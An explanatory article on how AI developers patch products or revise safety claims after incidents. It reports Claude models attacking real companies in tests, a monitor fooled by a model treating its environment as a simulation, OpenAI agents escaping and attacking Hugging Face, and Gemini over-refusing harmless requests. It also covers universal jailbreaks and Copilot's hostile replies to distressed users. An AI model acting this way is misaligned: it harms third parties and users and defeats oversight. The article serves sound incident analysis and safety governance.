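# How AI developers respond to incidents: surface patches and revised alignment claims

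## What developers claim about a model before release

Companies that release AI models also publish statements about how those models behave. When a model misbehaves, the company can change the product, the model or the statements. In July 2025, xAI deleted a line from the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, after it posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdrew its earlier explanation that several break-ins by its models during security tests were closer to operational failures. It now attributes them partly to faults in the models' reasoning and conduct.

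xAI's edit changed what Grok had in front of it and left open what the underlying model tends to do. Anthropic's correction, by itself, changed no product, but it changed what a reader may believe about Claude. The statement that Anthropic took back dated from a few weeks earlier, after the break-ins. Most of the statements that an incident can call into question are older, because developers make them when a model comes out.

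### Weights and the deployment layer

A chat product is built around a language model, a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine these likelihoods. The product builds its answer one piece at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An agent is the same kind of model with tools for actions such as running commands or editing files. The result of each action is added to the text that the model continues.

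The deployment layer is everything a developer places around the weights. It includes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that precede a user's conversation. It also includes filters, which are separate programs that block some inputs, outputs or actions. Many filters are classifiers, models that only sort text into categories such as "permitted" and "forbidden". Monitors check conversations or agent runs for signs of trouble, and usage limits restrict who may do what and how much.

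OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a layer of safeguards around three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. While Sol or Terra writes an answer on a sensitive subject, classifiers read the model's internal activity and can pause the text until a further check clears or blocks it. In every conversation, a fast classifier also passes messages about biology or cybersecurity to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that cross its risk thresholds, and it gives vetted researchers a more permissive configuration. A biologist with that access and an ordinary user can therefore send the same request to the same underlying model and get different results.

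Safeguards can greatly reduce what an attacker can get a model to do. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to comply with many different forbidden requests. With blocking switched off, an attacker using it could get Sol to solve 83 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks. The figure was 10 per cent with the safeguards of the time and zero after further mitigations. The zero applies only to that jailbreak, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, often within hours.

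A system prompt can change a model's behaviour without blocking anything. With earlier models, OpenAI used extra cautionary prompting to stop coding agents from overwriting a user's changes. For GPT-5.6, it trained the models to take that care and dropped the extra prompting. A user might notice no difference, though the caution now comes from the model's weights instead of the prompt. OpenAI also observed that system prompts stressing persistence can increase Sol's tendency to exceed its instructions.

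### Trained dispositions

A trained disposition is what a model tends to do across a range of inputs because of its weights, not because of one instruction or setting. It is conditional, meaning that when the model gets a certain kind of input, it does a certain thing at a certain rate. A model can have a disposition before it gets such input, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

Suppose a coding agent, asked to tidy a folder, deletes a file its user wanted to keep. The system prompt may have included an instruction to remove anything older than a month, in which case almost any model would have done the same. Randomness in the output may have caused a slip that would not recur in ten thousand runs. Or the agent may delete files whenever an instruction is vague, regardless of the system prompt. Distinguishing between these explanations requires running the request many times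 with different instructions and folders, and counting how often the agent deletes files.

Passing every test is also weak evidence that an agent is safe, because a developer testing in good faith can miss a rare fault that then appears in the first week after release. If the agent wrongly deletes a file in one session out of 10,000, the chance of seeing no wrongful deletions in 1,000 independent test sessions is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent. A million sessions after release would still produce about a hundred.

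Anthropic studied its models' 2026 break-ins by restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence in front of them. One internal research model had stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on attacking in most of the restarts, and Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, and it went ahead significantly less often when added clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack. A description of Opus 4.7's disposition therefore has to include what the model could see about authorisation, because "attacks real companies" would be too broad.

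### The four parts of an alignment claim

A pre-release alignment claim is a developer's statement, made before or at release, about how closely a model's dispositions match what the developer intends. An outsider can check such a claim only if it specifies the model, the behaviour, the conditions, and the rate or level of confidence. For example, the developer of an invented model, Heron 2, might write, "Heron 2, run as a coding agent with its default system prompt and no filters, deletes files without permission in fewer than one session in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence." Even if the testers saw no deletions, they would need about 30,000 independent sessions to support this claim.

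A product name such as "Heron 2" is a loose label for a set of weights. OpenAI notes that it continually updates its models, and that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. Outside testers often examine other versions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested two pre-release checkpoints (saved stages of training) of Sol and a special "railfree" version. Findings about a checkpoint apply to the released model only to the extent that the two are alike.

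Testers need a rule for what counts as the behaviour. Heron's testers, for example, must decide whether a vague "clean this up" amounts to permission. In its disallowed-content tests, OpenAI counts an answer as a failure if it breaks the relevant company policy, which is a narrow but usable rule. A bare statement that a model is "well aligned" has no such rule, so hardly any incident could contradict it.

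Test conditions cause the most trouble, because a reader may mistake a result about the weights for a result about the product, or the reverse. OpenAI says it runs its benchmark of difficult conversations "on the model without system-level safeguards", so that the model's underlying behaviour has to meet the company's safety bar. The score is therefore better evidence of the model's trained dispositions than a test of the finished product would be, but weaker evidence of what users will see, since filters will catch some of the failures. If harmful text later reaches users because a filter broke down, the benchmark result can still be correct. But if the model turns out to produce such text far more often than the tests indicated, the result was wrong, and adding a filter will not correct it.

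Other results in the same card depend on the system message as well as the weights. When a GPT-5.6 model operates a computer for a user, the system message contains the policy on when it must ask for confirmation, partly so that OpenAI can update the policy quickly. A good score on confirmation therefore reflects both the weights and that message. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar split between groups of users. The company's generally released models ship with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, while outside cyber evaluators work with models that have those safeguards reduced. The public may therefore learn little from an evaluation incident about how often customers would see the same behavior, but a good deal about what the model does without the classifiers.

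A model's error rate depends on which inputs the testers chose. OpenAI built its benchmark from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To get an estimate closer to ordinary use, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. The sample excluded conversations with images or other media, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. When OpenAI used the same method to simulate GPT-5.5 and compared the result with real traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

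A forecast such as 8.6 harassing replies in 100,000 implies that some will occur, so a screenshot of one doesn't contradict it. A rate well above the forecast in comparable conversations would be evidence against it.

### System cards, safety cases and defeaters

Developers publish most of these claims in system cards, which report a model's safety tests and the developer's conclusions from them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card covers the company's own tests, summaries from outside evaluators and the reasons for its risk ratings. OpenAI published the card on 9 July 2026 and updated it on 3 August with results from an automated attack system. System cards contain many results, and readers often have to work out which results support which conclusions, and how strongly.

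A safety case is meant to spell out that reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to fields such as car-making and healthcare. Their sketch of a safety case for an advanced AI model starts from the goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, then addresses two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each hazard covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, supported by data or results.

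Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers and the researchers around them have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Safety engineers start a safety case when they start a design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. In the AI literature, the case is usually written after development, and its argument for release is that nobody found a serious problem in the tests. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because test flights end without a crash. They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without the reasoning that should connect the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document is used to rubber-stamp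 a decision.

Some of this criticism goes too far. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, one of the criticised works, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) ask developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or to deploy, and they count design and training as part of development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses steps across a system's whole life. The comparison with aircraft also favours aircraft, because engineers can calculate much of what a wing will do. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks, so AI developers have to rely more on tests. The objection about timing still seems right, and it matters most for incidents, because a safety case completed on release day and never reopened can't include what users discover later.

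Safety engineers call such a discovery a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines defeaters as factors, conditions or events that weaken or invalidate a safety claim. In its example, unexpected turbulence higher up undermines the claim that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions". The paper stresses that new evidence can raise new defeaters after a system enters service, and proposes that engineers record each defeater's trigger, the system version it concerns, and the risk that remains after the remedy.

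An incident can show that the claim about Heron 2 is false, for example if logs record unauthorised deletions in fifty of 10,000 ordinary sessions with the default prompt and no filters. An incident can also undermine the inference from the test results to the claim without showing that the claim is false. Suppose investigators learn that Heron behaved well in testing because the test folders were recognisably artificial. The 30,000 clean sessions would then no longer support a conclusion about real users' folders. Anthropic found a gap of this sort after its break-ins. Its pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no intended solution within its scope. If a customer replaces Heron's default prompt with an order never to stop, and files disappear, the incident doesn't contradict the claim, which covers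 only the default prompt. The customer may still fairly ask why the developer tested no other prompts.

How much a defeater matters depends on what else supports the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case with a table of known defeaters, some still open, and a caution that their presence is not evidence that the case will fail. Many of them would defeat an argument that relied only on the AI's inability to do harm, but they matter less in this case because it relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards. One open defeater, rated "high", concerns the assumption that four properties are together sufficient, which requires that they share no failure mode.

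That requirement is hard to meet when a monitor relies on the model's reasoning. Anthropic ran new monitors of this type over its transcripts and found that they would have missed the most serious break-in, by Claude Mythos 5. In its written reasoning, the model treated the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. A developer that adds a monitor in response to a finding about a model's disposition therefore still has to show that the same disposition will not cause the monitor to fail.

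## How to tell a surface patch from a revised claim

After an incident, it helps to ask separately what the developer changed and what it said. Readers can easily mistake a large repair for an admission that its earlier claims were wrong, or a small edit for a denial.

A surface patch changes the deployment layer but leaves the weights, and the published claims about them, unchanged. A revised claim is an earlier statement about a model's dispositions that the developer has publicly withdrawn, weakened or re-rated. The table shows how the two questions combine for Heron 2, the invented coding agent whose developer claimed that it deletes files without permission in fewer than one session in 10,000.

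| | Earlier claim kept | Earlier claim revised |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment layer changed | The developer adds a confirmation box before every deletion and leaves the system card alone. | The developer adds the box and amends the card to "about 20 sessions in 10,000 without it". |
| Weights changed | The developer retrains Heron on examples of careful tidying and announces "improved reliability". | The developer retrains Heron, says the old figure was wrong, and publishes one for the new version. |

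Only the top-left cell describes a surface patch. In the cell below it, the developer retrains the model but hasn't told anyone, including customers who relied on the original figure, whether that figure was ever right. The developer may also use the tests that produced it to approve Heron 3. This cell is easy to misread because retraining looks like the most serious response available, and it may be the most serious engineering response.

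A developer can also revise a claim without fixing the product. Heron's developer might publish the higher deletion rate but leave Heron unchanged, reasoning that its customers keep backups. Publishing the rate wouldn't by itself make those customers safer, but they could use it to decide whether to keep using Heron.

### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to every incident:

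1. What did the developer change?
2. What cause did it name?
3. Did it withdraw or re-rate an earlier statement about the model's dispositions?
4. Did it change its pre-release tests?
5. Did it test the repair on the weights without the added layer?

A developer who says "We have fixed the issue" hasn't answered the first question, because the fix could be a filter, a new prompt or new weights under the old product name.

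The cause a developer names for an incident is also only the developer's account until someone tests it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as malicious text planted where an agent will read it, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. They argue that to tell which of these contributed, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. The developer often holds most of this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still at an early stage in AI safety and warns that merely collecting reports does not reduce risk.

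To count as a revision, a statement has to make clear which earlier claim no longer holds, or holds only in a weaker form. An apology such as "This fell short of our standards" doesn't do this, because it is compatible with every sentence in a system card.

The question about tests matters because the model passed them. If Heron's developer adds realistic folders to its test suite, it concedes that the old folders were poor evidence, even if it never mentions the old figure. The results of every other model that passed the old suite are then in doubt too.

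A working confirmation box prevents all unauthorised deletions, even if Heron still attempts them. Testers therefore have to switch the box off to find out whether Heron's weights have improved. After retraining, they also need to test it on new folders, because it may have learned to handle little beyond the training examples.

### Two experiments for locating a cause

Suppose Heron's developer added a line to the system prompt, "Finish the job without stopping to ask", and users began to lose files the same week. The developer deletes the line and blames it for the losses. Two experiments can test whether the line was the cause. In one, testers run the same weights with the same requests and tools, but without the line. In the other, they run other models with the line, and again without it as a baseline.

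The table gives invented rates of unauthorised deletion per 10,000 sessions, with 30,000 sessions behind each figure.

| Where the cause lies | Heron with the line | Heron without it | Other models with the line | Other models without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line | 400 | 0 | 380 | 0 |
| Heron's weights | 400 | 390 | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 400 | 20 | 30 | 2 |

If the line in the prompt is the cause, almost any model that receives it will delete files, and Heron will stop deleting them when the line is removed. In that case, editing the prompt was the right fix, and the original claim still holds because it covered the prompt as it stood at release. If the weights are the cause, removing the line barely helps, and the claim is badly wrong.

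The mixed case is the easiest to misjudge, because a surface patch removes most of the harm but leaves a false statement in the system card. Deleting the line cuts Heron's rate by 95 per cent, most complaints stop, and the developer can honestly report that its edit worked. But Heron without the line still deletes files in 20 sessions out of 10,000, which is ten times the rate of the other models and twenty times the ceiling in its developer's claim.

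Checking the claim requires only Heron's rate under the conditions that the claim specified. It doesn't require knowing what share of the deletions the line caused, which can't be determined from the four rates because adding the effects and multiplying them are both legitimate and give different results. If the effects are added, Heron's weights alone add 18 to the baseline of 2 and the line alone adds 28. That makes 48, so the combination accounts for most of the 400. If they are multiplied, Heron's weights raise the baseline tenfold and the line raises it fifteenfold. That makes 300, so the combination adds only 100.

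The comparison with other models also has a weakness. Developers train their models by similar methods on similar text, so a line that misleads all of them may expose a shared fault. The comparison indicates what is usual, which may not be acceptable. If Heron's developer had promised that Heron would ask before deleting anything, whatever its prompt, the 400 deletions would have broken that promise even if every rival model had done the same.

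Outsiders need the exact wording of a suspect prompt line to test it on other models. To run Heron without that line, they need the same weights and control over the prompt. If the developer replaces the weights soon after an incident, even for good reasons, outsiders may be unable to run that second experiment.

### Hard cases

A rollback is not a surface patch, because it replaces the current weights with an earlier version, even though it involves no new training. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in 2025. Whether a rollback comes with a revised claim depends on what the developer says about the version it removed. If the developer says only that users disliked the update, it leaves in place its earlier assurances about that version and the tests that version passed.

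Developers sometimes patch the product now and promise a better model later. Until that model arrives, only the deployment layer has changed. A developer that promises to fix the weights implies that they caused the problem, and the promise becomes a revised claim if the developer also says which earlier statement was wrong. Good results from Heron 3, once it is released, would not show that a claim about Heron 2 was correct.

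Sometimes a model behaves badly because it follows a badly written rule, which is one possible explanation for Grok's posts before xAI edited its instructions. Developers want models to follow the system prompt, so this obedience may be consistent with everything they have claimed, and changing the rule may fix the fault. Calling the change a "surface patch" describes where it was made and isn't a criticism. However, developers also want models to refuse some instructions. If a developer's claim covered harmful or careless prompts, a model that obeys such a prompt is evidence against the claim.

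A developer that has published no claim about the behaviour has nothing to revise. The right entry is "no claim", because "claim kept" would make a silent company look steadier than one that published a figure and corrected it. Whatever the silent company says after the incident is its first claim, and people can judge the next incident against it.

### Where a revision would appear

A change log, the dated list of alterations to a product, is a good place to learn that the weights have changed, but an entry such as "improved reliability" doesn't revise any claim. An addendum to a system card is more likely to revise one, but new results can leave every old conclusion unchanged, so the reader has to compare the conclusions before and after. Incident reports usually explain one event, and the withdrawal of a claim made at release may be a single sentence deep in the report.

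Many risk ratings measure something other than alignment, so a change in rating, though easy to notice, may not be a revised alignment claim. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets AI safety laws, the tiers for "loss of control" mainly describe what a model can do. Tier 2, for instance, covers models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A model could move up a tier because it became more skilled, without becoming more inclined to misbehave, or it could become more inclined to misbehave and stay in its tier. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

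### What European rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes close to requiring companies to revise their claims. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may comply with the EU's AI Act by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview states that the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

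A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each covered model. The report includes the system prompt, a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, in effect a list of defeaters written in advance. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to the risks of the "fully elicited" model, one that testers have pushed to show what it can do. This comparison comes close to testing how the weights behave without the added layer.

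Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". Examples include a material change in the model's propensities and developments that undermine the validity of its tests. Another is a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model", so a company may have to update its report on one model because of an incident with another.

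After an incident, the only deadline for updating the report is "a reasonable amount of time". If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish updating the report before the changed model goes on the market. A substantial retraining would probably count as such a change, but a one-line edit to a prompt might not. Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the report changed.

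This duty only requires a company to reassess the risks, and the company can conclude that they remain acceptable on new grounds. The public may see little of the process, because the AI Office gets the full report but signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

Serious incidents require separate reports. The first is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm (five for a serious cybersecurity breach), and covers what happened and what the company has done about it. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must include a root cause analysis, which has to describe the model's outputs and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. This schedule gives the company some time to run experiments before it has to name a cause.

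### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers corrections in less detail. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. Large developers set their own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

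SB 53's provisions on transparency and incident reports do not require a developer to correct a published report after an incident. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest pre-release claim that later proves false would normally fall under that exception. The wording is unclear on whether a developer "makes" a statement again by leaving it online after learning that it is wrong.

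Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state of California within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. It need not give a cause or compare the event with earlier claims. Developers may, but need not, amend a report when they learn more. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the state will produce only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

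The definition is also narrow. All but one of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

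OpenAI then asked California to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Better reporting would help officials learn what happened, but it would not by itself make a developer correct its system card.

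General law may cover public statements that SB 53 does not. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. These are allegations, but if a court accepts them, a developer could have to pay for an inaccurate safety assurance even where no AI statute required it to correct the statement.

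### How OpenAI treats updates

OpenAI wrote its framework to meet both the Californian and the European rules. In it, OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model may fail, and to determining the root cause of safety incidents. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will carry out a new risk assessment and then update the Model Report "as appropriate" if the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined", for example by a serious incident.

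OpenAI's central test follows the European code closely, but the details are looser. Its examples omit near misses, incidents with similar models, and doubts about the validity of tests. The code requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, while OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether an update is needed. OpenAI makes no such commitment for models the EU AI Act doesn't cover, or for the system cards it publishes at launch.

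The most important difference for trained dispositions is the word "propensities". The code lists a material change in a model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" as a ground for an update, and its six-monthly exception for unchanged models covers all three. OpenAI mentions only capabilities in both places. If retraining left Heron's capabilities the same but made it delete files without permission far more often, the change would fit the code's example but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's list is only illustrative, and its general test could still catch such a model. At the six-monthly check, however, OpenAI's wording would allow the company to treat an update as unnecessary.

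## Limits, filters and withdrawn features at Microsoft, Google and Meta

When Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, neither the European code nor California's SB 53 existed, and developers decided for themselves what to restrict after an incident and how much to explain. Microsoft shortened conversations and later tightened its filters. Google withdrew a feature, and Meta rewrote its rules and blocked teenagers from part of its service. These measures can protect people quickly, but the companies differed in how much they disclosed about the models.

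### What Microsoft said before release

Microsoft (2023) launched the new Bing on 7 February as a preview with a waiting list. Its announcement credited Prometheus, the company's name for its way of working with a new OpenAI model, with "improved safety". It added that Microsoft and OpenAI had been "intentional in implementing safeguards to defend against harmful content". Readers could not check either statement, because the first has no baseline and the second describes only effort. Neither specifies a behaviour, condition or rate, so the entry for Microsoft's pre-release claim about the model's dispositions should be "no claim".

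Microsoft did have evidence about the model. Its testers began to examine GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing, in late summer 2022, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the company's safety work last updated that April. Together with OpenAI, they ran the model without additional safeguards and tried to make it produce harmful responses, a practice known as red teaming. Other testers later red-teamed the finished product. The account describes these methods but does not report how often the model produced harmful responses without the additional safeguards.

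Problems began within days of the launch. When a reporter from The Verge asked for gossip about Microsoft, the chatbot claimed to have spied on its developers through their webcams, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from DeepLearning.AI. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced an exchange in which Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus.

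At least one user complained about Bing's chatbot before its launch. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user of Microsoft's support forum called the bot rude in a post titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Sydney was an early code name for the product. But Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaint of this type. A single post is weak evidence of how common the behaviour was, and its author had sworn at the bot. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers.

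### Bing's turn limits

About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that did not fit "our designed tone". Microsoft suggested two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company added that getting the model to reflect a user's tone in this way took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

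The way Bing worked makes both causes plausible. For each reply, the model received the user's message, the recent conversation, search results and the "metaprompt", Microsoft's name for the system prompt. As a conversation grew, earlier exchanges could make up more of the model's input, while the metaprompt stayed much the same. If the user and the model had been arguing, the model then had more of that argument to continue.

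On 17 February, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the old conversation from the model's input. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* justified the cap by reporting that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures suggest that few people would miss long chats, but they are weaker evidence that the problem was rare, since 1 per cent of a million conversations is 10,000.

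Bing also stopped discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Microsoft did not mention this restriction in its post about the caps.

Four days later, the company began to loosen the limits.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
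| March | 15 | 150 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft first raised the chat limit in response to users who wanted longer chats back. Digital Trends reported that Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, cited "steady progress with quality of experience" as the reason for the increase to ten turns. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported the next increase, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* reported the one in June.

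Microsoft had linked Bing's misbehaviour to sessions of 15 or more questions, but by mid-March it allowed 20 per session. The cap therefore no longer prevented sessions of that length. Either something else had improved Bing's behaviour, or Microsoft had decided to tolerate the remaining problems.

By then, Microsoft had also added a tagging system to help the model track who had said what, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. This would directly address the first of the two causes Microsoft had given, by making the user's words easier to distinguish from search results and the bot's own replies. Users could also choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" chats. In the release notes for this feature, Microsoft wrote that it had improved behaviours that had made some responses "appear defensive or adversarial". This description of February's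 replies is franker than "repetitive", but Microsoft didn't say in the notes whether the improvement came from new weights, a new metaprompt or a filter.

Microsoft had introduced turn limits because long chats confused the model. But by September, in a post quoted by OnMSFT, Parakhin was describing the 30-turn limit as mostly a way to throttle bots and a reminder to start a new conversation when the topic changed.

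### What Microsoft conceded

Microsoft said that the model "gets confused in long sessions" and "reflects the user's tone." Both are claims about the model's dispositions, because they describe what it tends to do when its input has a certain feature. They were Microsoft's first public claims of this kind, so they did not revise any earlier ones.

Microsoft also wrote in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that long, intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and gave this as its reason for testing in the open. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, likewise said that the company had expected new problems and had staged the release to learn from early users. A small preview is a sensible way to find rare faults, but long conversations weren't an unusual use of a chatbot, and testers could have held some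 before the launch.

By April, Microsoft had a method for testing conversations in bulk. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a second AI system used them to play the user. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. The score measured how well the new Bing as a whole, including its filters, limited harmful content, so it couldn't show whether the weights had improved. The method might also have missed the February replies, depending on how long the simulated conversations ran and whether declaring love to a married man counted as harmful.

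### Copilot in 2024

In November 2023, Microsoft renamed the product Copilot in Bing. Three months later, users of Copilot were again posting disturbing replies.

*Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reported two exchanges with Copilot. In one, a user wrote that they had post-traumatic stress disorder and that emojis would cause them "extreme pain". Copilot used one anyway, apologised, and did it three more times. It then wrote, "I don't care if you live or die." In the other, Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should "end it all". Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, but in the same reply it added, "Or maybe I'm wrong," and suggested that he might not deserve happiness or peace.

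Microsoft said the behaviour was limited to a small number of prompts that people had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". It strengthened its filters to detect and block such prompts. The Daily Dot reported that Microsoft told Futurism, a technology site, that the replies were "an exploit, not a feature". Fraser denied doing anything "particularly sneaky or tricky".

Microsoft combined a surface patch with a claim that people would not experience such replies "when using the service as intended". That claim depends on what counts as intended use, which is not entirely clear. The emoji message looks like a trap, and a reasonable developer might exclude it. Fraser's question is harder to exclude because someone in real distress could type the same words, and the model can't tell a data scientist's motives from a patient's. Earlier messages in his chat may have influenced the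 reply. To find out, testers would need to rerun the exchange with and without them.

The explanation from 2023 doesn't fit these cases well. Neither depended on a session of 15 questions, and neither user had set a cruel tone for the model to reflect. The emoji exchange may have a different cause. Once a reply contains an emoji, the model is continuing a text in which an assistant hurts someone who has just begged it not to. An apology is one likely continuation. If another emoji follows the apology, it becomes more natural to continue the text as a malicious assistant. This is a guess, but testers could check it by placing emojis in the model's reply themselves and counting how often hostility followed.

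Similar behaviour had therefore returned, though not necessarily from the same cause, since Microsoft could have changed the weights, the system prompt and the filters during the year between the two episodes. The Copilot replies still undermine any inference that the problem must have gone away because Microsoft could safely raise Bing's caps. Quiet months with 30-turn chats showed that ordinary users rarely complained, but not how the model would respond to a single odd or desperate message.

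Microsoft kept developing filters. ITPro Today's *Microsoft Creates Tools to Stop Users From Tricking Chatbots* reported that the company soon offered business customers tools that detect suspicious inputs and block them in real time. These tools address deliberate trickery, which Microsoft had named as the cause. If the cause was instead a tendency in the chatbot that innocent messages could also trigger, a filter trained to recognise trickery might let those messages through.

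### Google's pause on images of people

In February 2024, many users found that Google's chatbot, Gemini, produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong race. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, noted that critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke". Three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from creating any images of people.

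The next day, Google senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. It had also tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity. This second adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

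Raghavan's post is more informative than Microsoft's posts about Bing. It identifies a choice Google made, its purpose and the kind of request that Gemini mishandled as a result. A reader could use this to predict new failures, such as Gemini also getting the members of a particular historical army wrong, and could have tested the prediction if the feature had still been available.

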